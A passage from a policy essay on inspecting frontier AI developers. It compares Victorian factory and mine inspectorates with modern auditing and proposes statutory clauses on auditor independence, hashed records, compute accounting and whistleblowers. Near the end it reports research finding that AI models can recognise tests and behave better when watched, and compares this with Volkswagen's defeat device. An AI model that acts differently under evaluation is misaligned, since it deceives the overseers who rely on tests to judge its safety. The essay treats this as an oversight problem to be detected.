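There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an AI inspectorate can visit all of them. It must still choose which model versions, training runs, security logs and members of staff to examine at each company. Inspectors should choose most of these based on their suspicions and the rest at random. Random checks give the developer a reason to keep everything in order, and they show inspectors whether they have been suspecting the right things. However, no one could measure the benefit as Levine and colleagues did, because workplace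 injuries are common enough to count, while the disasters that AI inspections are meant to prevent are rare or have never happened.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best experiment on private auditors also comes from Gujarat. Plants there had to hire an auditor each year to measure their pollution and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, much as developers will under the Illinois law and the White House Accord.

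In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report a two-year trial at 473 plants. About half kept the existing arrangement. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. A separate team returned unannounced to some plants to repeat the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

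Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the repeat measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent. Many of the false readings sat just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant that was breaking the limit. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants accounted for most of the fall.

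Some auditors worked under both arrangements at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so incompetence alone doesn't explain the false readings. The researchers introduced the changes largely together, so the trial can't show which mattered most. A legislature that copied only the random assignment might get a smaller effect.

AI differs from Gujarat's factories in ways that make the reform harder to copy. A second team can remeasure a chimney's emissions in an afternoon, and it can rerun a test on an AI model, but it has no similar way to check an auditor's opinion of whether a company takes safety seriously. The AI market is also smaller. If there are six developers and five competent auditing firms, every auditor will expect to work with every developer again, whoever makes the assignments. An auditor who hopes to sell the same developer other services has a further reason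 to be lenient, so any AI statute should include the 1854 committee's ban on outside business.

Charitable funding is another way to reduce auditors' dependence on the developers they audit. METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. It still depends on developers for access, which they can refuse next time.

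A state inspector is harder for a company to remove than a private auditor it has hired. In 1855 an association of mill owners petitioned the Home Secretary to remove the factory inspector Leonard Horner from office. The Home Secretary reprimanded Horner for provoking them but kept him in his post. A company that dislikes its private auditor can choose another when the contract ends.

Three more subsections of the specimen clause would deal with these points:

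> (10) The regulator chooses who carries out each inspection or audit. Developers pay for this work through a levy that the regulator sets in advance, and are not allowed to pay an inspector or auditor directly.

> (11) Inspectors and auditors may not hold shares in a frontier AI developer or do other paid work for one. They may not inspect a company that employed them in the previous two years, or join a company within a year of inspecting it.

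> (12) The regulator must inspect every frontier AI developer at least once a year. It must choose some of the models, records and witnesses at random, and must repeat a random sample of each auditor's tests.

Subsection (10) works with private auditors or state inspectors. A levy set in advance also prevents a developer from threatening to withhold the fee after an unwelcome finding.

### Staffing an AI inspectorate

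Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors partly because private firms can pay specialists market salaries. This is a good argument, since Britain's AI Security Institute has advertised senior research posts at up to about £145,000, which is high for the civil service but well below what a leading developer pays in salary and shares. Victorian governments had the same difficulty. The Home Office paid mines inspectors much less than factory inspectors, then complained that they were second-rate men looking for an easy life.

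Even so, some governments have managed to hire. In 2025 the British institute had more than 100 technical staff, and the European Commission put the staff of its AI Office at more than 125. Not all of the Office's staff would examine models, because it also employs lawyers, economists and administrators and promotes the use of AI in Europe. The American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the federal standards agency NIST and started with much less money than the British institute. Congress provided $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024, whereas Britain put £100 million in 2023 into the taskforce that became its institute.

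By a rough calculation, an inspectorate might need about 50 staff. Suppose that six developers each release four major models a year, and that eight specialists spend six weeks examining each release. That comes to 1,152 weeks of work a year, or about 26 full-time specialists if each works 44 weeks. Investigators, security staff and managers might double the total. Britain's institute already has more people than that, though most of them do research that would have to continue.

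Timing is the hardest part, and the average doesn't show it. Developers often release models within weeks of their rivals, and three releases in the same month would occupy 24 of the 26 specialists at once. Private firms could supply extra people at such times under subsection (10). Permanent officials would still have to choose the tests, hold the right of entry and check the auditors' work, and they would need enough technical skill to notice the auditors' mistakes.

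## Surprise visits, concealment and the checking of records

An inspector saw only the people who were in the mill when he arrived. The 1833 Act let him enter at any hour while the mill was working, but it did not help him arrive unexpectedly.

### The mill near Bury

On 23 November 1838, in a mill near Bury in Lancashire, Leonard Horner noticed a girl who looked too young for her hours. She had worked twelve hours a day for more than two years, though the law allowed such hours only from the age of thirteen. Her father, who employed her as his piecer (the assistant who joined broken threads), admitted that she was between eleven and twelve. Horner recorded in *Inspectors of Factories*, his report to the Home Secretary the following January, that her certificate of age was dated 17 August 1836, when she was little more than nine.

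The surgeon who had signed the certificate could not explain it after so long. Horner thought the surgeon respectable and concluded that someone had obtained the certificate by fraud. He believed the mill's owner knew nothing about it and did not blame him.

Horner expected the Home Secretary to ask why nobody had stopped this sooner. He explained that the girl had probably been absent or hidden at earlier visits, because "our being in the neighbourhood is speedily known" and lawbreakers then took steps to avoid detection. He was supposing this, since he did not report that anyone had admitted hiding her. The mill may not have needed to hide her, because superintendents could read her certificate in the counting-house but had no right to enter the room where she worked. Her discovery therefore depended on Horner's own visits. He went to eighteen towns and villages that quarter, while he and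 his four superintendents spent much of their time compiling statistics for the House of Commons.

Haslingden, Edenfield, Ramsbottom and Bury, all on his list, are a few miles apart along one valley, so once an inspector had surprised the first mill, someone could easily warn the next.

The *Factories Act 1833* also meant that owners had warning of some visits. Inspectors tried cases as well as finding them, and section 35 required people to bring their complaints at or before the inspector's next visit, "duly notified", so he had to announce some of his visits in advance. Under the same section, the complainant had to give the accused written notice within fourteen days of the offence. As worded, that limited Horner to prosecuting the last fortnight of more than two years of illegal work. An owner who hid a child for two weeks after an offence could not be prosecuted for it. An AI statute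 should start the time limit when the regulator discovers the offence, since a training run could stay hidden for much longer than a fortnight.

### Disguises and tidy pits

*Notes on the Mining Districts*, an 1856 summary of Tremenheere's latest report, records that women still worked in the collieries of South Wales, in some cases wearing men's clothes "to avoid discovery". Parliament had banned them from working underground thirteen years before the report. A poor disguise was enough, because Tremenheere did not go underground and the technical inspectors rarely visited.

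Boys under ten were also working underground illegally, in growing numbers, but the summary does not mention anyone disguising them. One manager refused to stop employing them because "the other managers were allowing it", in a district where the authorities had twice paid for expensive prosecutions. A woman in a pit was an obvious breach, but nobody could tell a boy of nine from a boy of ten by looking. Proving his age took a document, and Tremenheere complained in 1847 that the mines Act, unlike the factory Acts, did not require one.

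Owners could also clean up before an inspector came. When the 1850 Act took effect, according to Boyd's *Coal Mines Inspection*, "a general sweeping and brushing took place in all the colliery districts". Then months passed without a visit, except after fatal accidents, and the owners "soon resumed their old ways". The expectation of a visit improved the pits for a while, so an inspector who came on the expected day would have seen them at their best. The improvement also suggests that a credible threat of inspection has some value before anyone arrives.

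### Which Victorian records an inspector could check

Records were supposed to cover the time when no inspector was present. The registers that inspectors ordered under section 18 of the 1833 Act showed each child's sex, hours and any absence through sickness.

The owner or his clerk wrote the register, so an owner who overworked a child could enter a legal day. An inspector could compare the entry with what he saw during his visit and what the workers told him, but he could not observe earlier days himself. An inspector quoted in the encyclopedia article *Factory bill* remarked that lights in the windows showed outsiders how long a mill ran, but not how long any one worker stayed, which was why the relay system was so hard to police. The 1878 Factory and Workshop Act later gave inspectors an outside standard for time, with a section on regulating hours by a public clock.

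Section 24 of the 1833 Act dealt with the problem more cleverly, by removing the need to prove that a child had been working. If a child stayed beyond the legal nine hours in a room with machinery, or almost anywhere else within the mill's outer walls, the owner was liable to the same penalty as for employing the child, "without any Evidence of the Employment". Parliament exempted playgrounds in public view, and schoolrooms and waiting rooms without machinery if they were open to inspection.

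Age certificates were unreliable even though they came from someone other than the owner. Under the 1833 Act a child had to appear before a local surgeon or physician, and a magistrate or inspector had to countersign the certificate within three months. Parents could choose the doctor, and could send an older child in place of a younger one. Horner reported that his staff had found more forged and falsified baptism certificates in the last quarter of 1838 than in any earlier period. Anyone who forged a certificate, or knowingly signed a false one, risked up to two months in prison, but parents could earn a full day's wages from a child who passed for thirteen.

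The *Factories Act 1844* made it harder to pass one child off as another. An inspector could dismiss the certifying surgeons he appointed. A certificate from any other doctor needed the signature of a magistrate who was neither a factory occupier nor the father, son or brother of one. The magistrate had to see the child in person and have proof that this was the child the doctor had certified.

Some people looked for evidence of age that a parent could not forge. In 1837 the London dentist Edwin Saunders proposed judging children's ages by their teeth. He addressed his argument, *The Teeth a Test of Age*, to both Houses of Parliament. An 1838 review with the same title agreed that every test yet proposed would fail in many cases if used alone, and blamed both employers and workers for the deception. *The Teeth from a Medico-Legal Aspect*, published in 1883, reported that Saunders had examined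 large numbers of children and that later data generally confirmed his results. A dentist could not determine an exact birthday, but he could have told Horner's surgeon that a child of nine was not thirteen. A public register was the better long-term answer, but civil registration of births began in England and Wales only in July 1837, so it could not prove that anyone was thirteen until 1850.

From 1844, new occupiers had to send a notice giving the factory's location, what it made, and "the Nature and Amount of the moving Power", meaning its steam engines or waterwheels. An inspector could check the notice by looking at the building and the machinery.

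The most important record in a mine was the plan of the workings, which the 1850 Act required owners to keep. The Mining Remediation Authority's *practical illustrated guide to identifying and understanding and orientating coal mine plans* (2026) explains that rival operators were secretive, so many plans showed little more than the outline of the workings, the shafts and a north arrow. Owners kept more detailed plans at the mine, where some may have been lost. Dunn reported in 1851 that almost all the collieries in his district had plans, though some were defective.

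An inspector could test a plan of current workings by going underground with it. Once the owner had abandoned a section and it had flooded or collapsed, usually nobody could check the plan again. Miners who dug towards old workings relying on an inaccurate plan could break through into the water. From 1872, Parliament made owners of closed mines deposit their plans and kept those plans confidential for ten years, but the requirement did not help with mines that had already closed. In 1925, after two such floods, the Secretary for Mines had to appeal publicly for old plans in private hands.

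By 1887 the UK Parliament had given inspectors the power to require a mine's owner or manager to mark the current state of the workings on the plan while the inspector waited. Hiding part of the workings or producing an inaccurate plan was an offence, unless the person could show that he had not known. The inspector could also order a new survey at the owner's expense.

| Record | Who made it | What an inspector could check it against | What he had to take on trust |
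|---|---|---|---|
| Register of children's hours | Mill owner | Who was in the mill during the visit, and what workers said | The hours when no inspector was there |
| Age certificate | A doctor, from 1844 usually one the inspector had appointed | The child's appearance, baptism records and later birth records | That the child and the papers belonged together |
| Notice of a new factory | Occupier | The building and its engine | Very little |
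| Report of a death in a mine | Colliery owner | The coroner's notice of the inquest | Accidents that killed nobody |
| Plan of current workings | Colliery owner | The workings themselves | Any part he did not visit |
| Plan of abandoned workings | Colliery owner | Usually nothing | Almost everything |

The 1850 Act provided an independent check on the record of deaths. An owner had to report a fatal accident to the Secretary of State within twelve hours, and the coroner had to give two days' notice before holding an inquest. An owner who hid a death from the government would therefore also have had to hide it from the coroner.

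### Records an AI developer would keep

A developer's ordinary work already produces much of what Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see. A training log, for example, records a run's settings, the data it used, and any faults and restarts. The developer writes nearly all of these records itself, as the mill owner wrote his register, and can edit them faster than he could.

A developer would also have plenty of warning. Staff would learn of an inspection when the inspector arrived at reception, or sooner if the inspector asked for a login. The specimen clause makes an inspector's credentials expire after each inspection, so the inspector would have to request access every time. Somebody in another building could then delete a log or take a model offline before the inspector started work. A visit to one company would probably alert the others within the hour, so an inspectorate that wants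 surprise should visit several on the same morning.

A better solution is to make the records hard to change later without detection. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different hash. If a developer sends the regulator hashes of its logs every day, the regulator learns nothing about the contents but can later check whether the logs have been changed. The developer could still write a false entry on the day, but it would have to do so before it knew which entries an inspector would check. It could not secretly alter old entries after hearing that an inspector was coming, as a mine manager might have the pit swept before a visit.

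Hashes would also make a model register more reliable. The regulator needs a list of the models a developer has trained, including those it never released, just as the factory office needed a list of factories. A hash of each version's weights would let an inspector confirm that the version on the test machine is the version the company sells, much as the 1844 rule required a magistrate to have proof he was looking at the right child. However, an inspector cannot use hashes to find a model that the developer left off the list, and has to look for the compute that trained it instead.

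Incident files would be the weakest of these records because AI has no equivalent of the coroner. If a model helps someone commit fraud, or behaves dangerously in an internal test, the developer may be the only party that knows a model was involved. California's SB 53 provides a partial substitute by requiring the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept incident reports from the public as well as from developers. Public reports will help with harm that outsiders can see, but not with failures inside the company. Inspectors could compare the incident file with customer complaints, insurance claims and internal messages from the same week.

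### Checking a declared training run

The compute behind a model is the easiest of these claims to check with arithmetic. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual sums that chips perform. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ of them, so a developer near that line has a reason to declare a low number. An inspector can estimate the true figure as follows:

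compute = number of chips × running time in seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that the run achieves. It is always below 100 per cent, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

Leading developers seldom publish enough detail to try this, but some smaller ones do. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on two language models, gives about 88,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's B200 chips for the larger model and declares 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP. It gives only the total hours, but 500 chips running for 176 hours, a little over a week, would produce the same total. Each chip's peak speed in this calculation is about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If the chips had run perfectly, the total would have been:

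500 × 633,600 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ = 7.1 × 10²³ FLOP

The declared figure is 65 per cent of that, which is high. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on another model, measured average utilisation of about 21 per cent in one stage of training and 8 per cent in another. An inspector who had only the chip-hours and had to assume a rate could reach very different answers:

| Assumed utilisation | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Declared figure as a multiple of the estimate |
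|---|---|---|
| 8%, the low stage in *EngGPT2* | 5.7 × 10²² | 8.1 |
| 21%, the higher stage in *EngGPT2* | 1.5 × 10²³ | 3.1 |
| 30%, a common cautious assumption | 2.1 × 10²³ | 2.2 |
| 65%, implied by the declaration | 4.6 × 10²³ | 1.0 |
| 100%, the physical ceiling | 7.1 × 10²³ | 0.65 |

The mismatch in the middle rows is not a sign of deception. *Thomson* explains that its developers took the utilisation rates from measurements on their smaller model, and the result is more than double what a flat 30 per cent would give. A company trying to stay under a legal threshold would have chosen the lower number. An inspector should still ask for the larger run's own log, because the developers assumed that the smaller model's rates would apply to that run.

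The last row is more useful for enforcement because the inspector does not have to rely on the developer's claims about efficiency. Whatever the utilisation, 88,000 hours on these chips at that speed could not have produced more than 7.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about 7 per cent of the EU's threshold. The ceiling depends on the number format, since these chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but doubling it still leaves the run far below the threshold.

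*Thomson* also describes a second way to calculate the figure, from the model instead of the machines. Training compute is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (learned numbers) active for each token (a fragment of text) and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. A model with 30 billion active parameters would need about 2.6 trillion tokens to reach 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP. An inspector with access to the weights can count the parameters directly, so a developer that understated its compute would also have to falsify its record of the training data.

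### Who vouches for the chip-hours

The ceiling is only as reliable as the count of chip-hours, and the developer keeps that count, just as the mill owner kept the register. Public disclosure would not settle the count either. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), which sets out criteria for scoring developers' disclosures about their models, asks for hardware hours to only one significant figure, so a developer could honestly report 149,000 hours as 100,000.

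Other companies hold better evidence. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers report each customer's total compute twice a year to the American export-control bureau or to accredited auditors, applying the formula above to their allocation logs and bills. A cloud provider has little reason to undercount hours that it charges for. A developer that owns its data centre has no such bills, but it does buy electricity, and the paper suggests power use as another way to infer utilisation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes sensors, placed outside the chips, that would count the hours the chips were active. Like the lit windows of a mill, these would show an inspector when the machines were running, but they would also keep recording after the inspector left.

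An inspector who has checked one run still can't rule out a second, undeclared one. That requires what researchers call compute accounting, in which the developer accounts for everything its chips did and the inspector checks that the declared jobs add up to the site's capacity. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could use this method to prove it had not trained a model above a given size. To test whether a declared job is genuine, the inspector can choose part of it to be rerun.

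The smaller the undeclared run, the more closely the account has to balance to reveal it. A site with 100,000 B200 chips has 876 million chip-hours available in a year. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 3.1 million chip-hours, or 0.35 per cent of the year's capacity. Faults and idle time alone could hide that. A run a hundred times larger would take 35 per cent, which is too much to hide in any plausible set of records. Compute accounting is therefore better at finding an undeclared frontier model than at enforcing a threshold that large companies passed long ago.

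Even honest accounts will not balance exactly, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a company that declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. An inspector who treats that gap as fraud will wrongly accuse honest companies, but one who accepts any gap of that size will allow a dishonest company to hide a second run half as large as the first. A statute should specify whether repeated calculations count, and require developers to log them separately.

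The inspector also has to know that the site exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses a register that would give every advanced chip a unique identifier and track it from manufacture to destruction. Such a register is practical because fewer than two dozen plants made chips this advanced in 2023. It would serve the same purpose for compute as the notice of "moving Power" did for mills, with the advantage that the chip's manufacturer could make the first entry before the developer had any control over the record.

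Two further subsections of the specimen clause could require these records:

> (13) The developer must keep a register of every model it trains above a size the regulator sets, whether or not it releases them; an account of all the compute it owns or rents and how it uses that compute; logs of training runs and of access to weights; and a file of safety incidents, including those it decided not to report. It must send the regulator hashes of these records daily.

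> (14) It is an offence to carry out a training run above the regulator's size limit without entering it in the account, whatever the purpose of the run. Time limits for prosecution start when the regulator discovers the offence.

Subsection (14) draws on section 24 of the 1833 Act. The regulator would have to prove only that the run took place, not what an undeclared model could do.

### Workers who talk

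On paper the girl near Bury was old enough for a full day's work, but Horner learned the truth by asking her father. The 1844 Act strengthened this method by letting inspectors question workers alone. Questioning works less well when the witness gains from the deception. The father lived partly on his daughter's wages, and he might have lied if she had not looked too young. An AI engineer who holds shares in the company has a similar reason to keep quiet. Inspectors can reduce this problem by questioning several people separately about the same event and comparing their answers with the log.

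Many workers who know about a danger never meet an inspector. After an explosion killed 35 people at Workington Colliery, Dunn found that some of the men had earlier refused to go down the pit but had not told him why. Those who did speak up had reason to be careful, and in 1858 one group of northern miners wrote to him anonymously. The 1833 factory Act allowed the court to give a complainant half of any fine, which could be as much as £10, but did not stop his employer from dismissing him.

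California's SB 53, by contrast, protects whistleblowers but does not reward them. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract to prevent them from reporting to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate, and may not punish them for doing so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage in one incident.

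If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it a monthly update on what the company is doing about the problem.

These are strong protections for a small group of people. An engineer who runs the training cluster may be the first to notice an undeclared run, but assessing risk may not be part of that engineer's job. The engineer would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law but not those who report a danger that is still legal. SB 53's definition excludes contractors. The White House Accord and the Illinois law both depend on private auditors, but SB 53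 does not list them among the people to whom an employee can safely report, so an engineer who answers an auditor's questions could lose the Act's protection.

> (15) No one may dismiss, penalise or sue a person for giving the regulator, an inspector or an appointed auditor information that the person reasonably believed to be true about a model's safety or security. This covers employees, contractors and former staff, and overrides any contract. The regulator must not reveal who provided the information unless that person consents or a court orders it.

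The rule on anonymity is hard to keep when only four people at a company knew about a run. An inspector who goes straight to the right log the day after a tip will identify the source almost as surely as by naming them. Routine visits and random checks give some cover, because the inspector can ask for that log along with twenty others.

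## Testing the process itself: how a mine differs from an AI model

Hugh Seymour Tremenheere inspected Britain's mines for years without going down one. *The Inspectorate*, a chapter on the history of his office, says his territory was the surface of some 2,000 coal mines. He could ask colliers there about their pay, hours and grievances, which was much of his duty under the 1842 Act.

He had only other people's word on ventilation, which he could not check from the surface. Maddison quotes his 1845 report on good practice he had come across, where "every attention was said to be scrupulously paid". His evidence could mislead him even on the subjects Parliament had assigned him. In July 1844, according to *Coal Mines Inspection*, he reported that Scottish collieries were observing the Act tolerably well. By the time of his report for 1845, several Scottish owners had faced legal proceedings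 for employing women underground.

### Eight hours at Haswell

On 28 September 1844 gas exploded in the Little Pit at Haswell Colliery, County Durham, and 95 men and boys died. NMRS's *Haswell Colliery Explosion* attributes 14 of the deaths to the blast and 81 to suffocation. The blast had knocked down the brick walls, called stoppings, that steered fresh air around the workings, which left the pit without ventilation.

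At the inquest the families' lawyer, William Prowting Roberts, asked for an independent examination of the pit by Matthias Dunn, the future mines inspector. The coroner refused. Maddison points out that he had been Lord Londonderry's political agent until 1841. Roberts used an adjournment to go to Brighton and put his case to the prime minister, Sir Robert Peel, who sent the scientists Michael Faraday and Charles Lyell. *Science in the pits* (James and Ray, 1999) traces their involvement to political pressure.

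Lyell and Faraday spent eight hours underground on 10 October. At one point the roof fell and cut Lyell off from Faraday. They had brought a mining expert from Gloucestershire who, they told the Home Office, had "no connexion with the mines of the north of England".

They found "some laxity in the safety procedures", as James and Ray put it in a passage Maddison quotes. The bag of gunpowder that Faraday sat on was one example. Yet in their letter to the Home Office they agreed with the jury's verdict of accidental death and cleared the owners and managers "from all blame". Perhaps this was because no Act yet set safety rules for collieries, so a carelessly run pit might break no rule and be no worse than its neighbours.

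Phillipps, the under-secretary at the Home Office, then asked them whether examining all the principal collieries of Durham and Northumberland would do any practical good. More than half the pitmen who gave evidence could not write, and the two scientists concluded in their report that educating miners, and especially the men in charge of them, would save more lives than "any system of Parliamentary inspection", as *Coal Mines Inspection* records. The experts at Haswell were thus lukewarm about expert inspection, even though people cite the case in favour of it.

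### What an examiner could measure in a pit

*Sir Humphry Davy and the coal miners of the world* (Thomas, 2015) describes how Faraday assisted Davy with the experiments behind the miners' safety lamp. The lamp's wire gauze cools the flame enough to stop it igniting firedamp (methane) outside the lamp. At the Haswell inquest, Faraday examined four damaged lamps from the pit. One gauze had scorch marks low down, as if gas had burned against it, and he took them as evidence that there had been gas in the mine. The marks were not made as a record, so nobody had a chance to write them up favourably.

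Miners could also use a safety lamp to detect firedamp before an accident. When they turned the flame down, firedamp showed as a pale blue "cap" above it. A trained observer could see the cap at roughly 2 per cent firedamp, below the level of about 5 per cent at which it can explode.

However, an examiner could miss gas because of poor eyesight. *The British Medical Association* (1908), a report on that year's meeting in Sheffield, describes tests on 48 colliers from 13 collieries who had an eye condition that makes still objects seem to wobble. All had marked difficulty seeing the cap unless the amount of gas was already dangerous. Magistrates had sometimes fined deputies, the colliery officials who checked for gas, for neglecting a warning they could not see. An AI evaluator can make the same honest mistake, because a model may have an ability that only a skilled tester can draw out.

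Airflow needed nothing more than a watch. At Haswell, Lyell recalled, one man let a pinch of gunpowder fall through a candle flame while another timed how long the smoke took to travel a known distance. The amount of air then follows from the size of the passage:

air per minute = (distance ÷ time in minutes) × height × width

If the smoke drifts 30 feet in ten seconds along a passage six feet high and five feet wide, the passage carries 5,400 cubic feet of air a minute. When 54 cubic feet of firedamp a minute seeps into that air, the mixture is about 1 per cent gas, which is too little to explode. If a roof fall releases six times as much, the mixture is close to 6 per cent gas and can explode.

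A measurement like this could be out of date by the evening. One experienced manager told the Haswell inquest that gas appeared when the barometer fell. Faraday and Lyell traced the explosion to a goaf, a worked-out area where gas could collect, and proposed drawing the gas off through a pipe. When the coal owners' committee criticised the plan, the two scientists replied in *Faraday and Charles Lyell to Samuel March Phillipps 27 March 1845* that a goaf full of firedamp one day might be free of it on later days, and that the Haswell goaves had since been examined and found clear.

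The same exchange showed the risk of generalising from one pit. The region had had eleven other major explosions in fourteen years, and the committee showed that at least ten had nothing to do with a goaf. Faraday and Lyell accepted the figure and asked for a public record of every accident, including its position in the mine and the state of the workings and ventilation, so that later investigators could reason from more than one case.

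### Copies and versions

A colliery had a fixed location, so an official who wanted to stop work there knew where to go. A developer can run thousands of copies of a model in several data centres at once, and Brundage and colleagues note that some customers receive custom weights and keep them in a data centre they control. If a developer publishes its weights, anyone can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. A right to enter the developer's premises does not give an inspector access to copies held elsewhere.

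Because an AI model can be copied exactly, it is mostly easier to examine than a mine. A fault found in one copy is present in every identical copy, whereas a mines inspector who had seen one pit knew little about the next. An inspector can also test a separate copy without interrupting the developer's customers. In a mine, the inspector's ride in the cage delayed the raising of coal.

But the copies have to be identical, and the inspector has to choose the right model. Developers keep many versions, including research models, previews for business partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Brundage and colleagues use "portfolio blindness" to mean auditing the best-behaved version and mistakenly treating it as typical. A colliery owner with several pits could have encouraged the same mistake by showing the inspector the best one.

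The same weights can behave differently in two products because the developer may change the standing instructions the model receives, the filters on its answers, the tools it can use, or the rules for routing requests between models. A hash of the weights would not reveal these changes. Auditors can compare statistical patterns in the behaviour of the model they tested and the one customers use to confirm that they are the same.

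An inspector who tests each part separately can also miss a danger that comes from how the parts combine. A model may refuse a harmful request in one conversation but supply the same help in pieces across several, or when it runs in software that lets it take many steps on its own. Mines had the same problem. The stoppings at Haswell may each have been sound, but one explosion destroyed enough of them to suffocate men the flames never reached.

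A certificate that a model is safe is therefore less useful when the model has several versions. This also strengthens the case for a broad right of entry, because an inspector who may examine only one named model cannot look for other versions.

### Findings that go out of date

Brundage and colleagues say an audit finding about an AI company can become misleading within days or weeks, so they would time checks to match how fast things change. Auditors would review the company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, and also examine each new release or serious incident. Software would continuously monitor the public product's settings and behaviour.

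A mine's shafts and main airways stayed unchanged for years, but the gas could change overnight. Collieries therefore had deputies check for gas routinely, and a government inspector who came once a year could usefully assess whether those checks were reliable. An AI inspector can do the same with a developer's release tests. Because models change quickly, there is good reason not to rely on an annual test of the model, but an annual inspection of how the developer tests its models still makes sense.

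### Harm in other places, with few agreed limits

Mine accidents killed people inside the mine, where an inspector could see hazards such as a cracked roof or torn gauze on a safety lamp before they caused the next accident. When an AI model helps a criminal write malicious software, the damage occurs on a stranger's computer and leaves no visible sign at the developer's office.

Some harms are invisible even to a tester who has the model. Brundage and colleagues say audits should cover risks such as addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm, which may only show up across many users over months. This is a weakness in the precedent that a wider right of entry does not fix. The inspector needs evidence from outside the premises, of the kind Faraday and Lyell wanted collected about every mine accident.

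The Victorian approach best fits theft of a model's weights and harm from models that a company uses internally. In both cases the source of the risk is within the developer's own operations, where an inspector can find it. For theft, it might be a weak lock or a careless password.

An AI inspector also has fewer numbers to work with. Firedamp explodes at about the same concentration in every pit, so an inspector can judge the danger from a gas reading. Scores on a test of hacking skill have no comparable danger threshold. Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion for a short audit, "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks", but two competent auditors could disagree about what counts as "reliably" and "novel". The EU's compute threshold is numerical, but it measures the size of a training run, which is a poor guide to what the model will do.

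The mines inspectors of 1850 also started without a statutory code, which suggests that a legislature can appoint inspectors before it has agreed on limits, as long as it doesn't expect them to certify anything as safe. Until the legislature sets limits, an inspector can check whether a developer kept to its own limits and whether those limits were sensible.

### Secrets that leak in both directions

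Secure rooms and expiring credentials reduce the risk that an inspector will copy a model, but they are still immature for the most sensitive material. Brundage and colleagues report a trial with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute that used secure enclaves to protect both the model and the evaluator's tests. So far the method has worked only on small systems that no customer uses.

An AI inspector also has to keep test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its next model on the answers, and the test will then measure little more than memory. A mine owner who knew that an inspector would measure the airflow in a particular passage could improve the air there, but he had to do so again for each pit, whereas training one model on leaked questions spoils the test for every copy of that model. The inspector therefore needs a supply of unpublished tests and a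 way to run them without the developer seeing them.

The case for inspection still holds, but these differences make inspection more expensive and give developers a more legitimate reason to resist it than most mill owners had.

### Volkswagen and the problem of recognised tests

In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University drove several diesel cars on American roads with measuring equipment on board. Two Volkswagens emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed, one up to 35 times the limit, although both models had passed their laboratory tests. After the researchers published their results in May 2014, Volkswagen offered technical excuses for more than a year. The company admitted cheating on the laboratory tests in September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not approve its next diesel models without an explanation.

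Software in the cars used signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure to detect when a car was on a test stand. It ran the pollution controls fully only during tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had software of this kind.

Brundage and colleagues cite official emissions laboratories as a good example of keeping a company from observing or influencing a test. Volkswagen was able to cheat without doing either, because the standard test followed a published routine and its engineers could write software in advance to recognise it.

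Research in 2025 and 2026 found a related problem in AI models. Leading models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and some behave better when they appear to recognise a test. This can happen without anyone programming it, because models learn from text that includes descriptions of AI tests, and their training may reward good behaviour in situations that look like tests. A developer could therefore pass an audit on misleading results without knowing it, and an inspector who searched its code would not find a line that caused the behaviour.

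The difference that most weakens the Victorian precedent is that a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Mine managers tidied their pits for visitors and parents lied about their children's ages, but the gas in the coal did not depend on who was watching, so an inspector who got past these deceptions could trust the measurement. An AI inspector may have full access to the right model, run the right test and still get a result that does not hold outside the test.

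The researchers in West Virginia caught Volkswagen by measuring cars in normal driving. An AI inspector can similarly examine records of real use, with users' names removed, or send test requests through ordinary customer accounts. With white-box access, researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it has recognised a test, and in some experiments they have suppressed those signs to see whether its behaviour gets worse. These methods reduce the problem, but no one can yet show that a model behaves the same whether or not it is being tested.

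### Where a model is easier to inspect

After an explosion, investigators had to work from a wrecked pit and could not recreate the ventilation and gas that had been there before the blast. If a developer has kept the version of a model that caused harm, an inspector can run it again. With the same weights, settings and random numbers, a test should give the same result or nearly the same, although small differences in how chips do the arithmetic can still change an answer.

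An inspector can also run a test thousands of times, which gives a statistical limit on how often a fault occurs. Suppose a model fails with probability p each time, and an inspector sees no failure in n independent trials. The largest p that would still produce such a clean record one time in twenty satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

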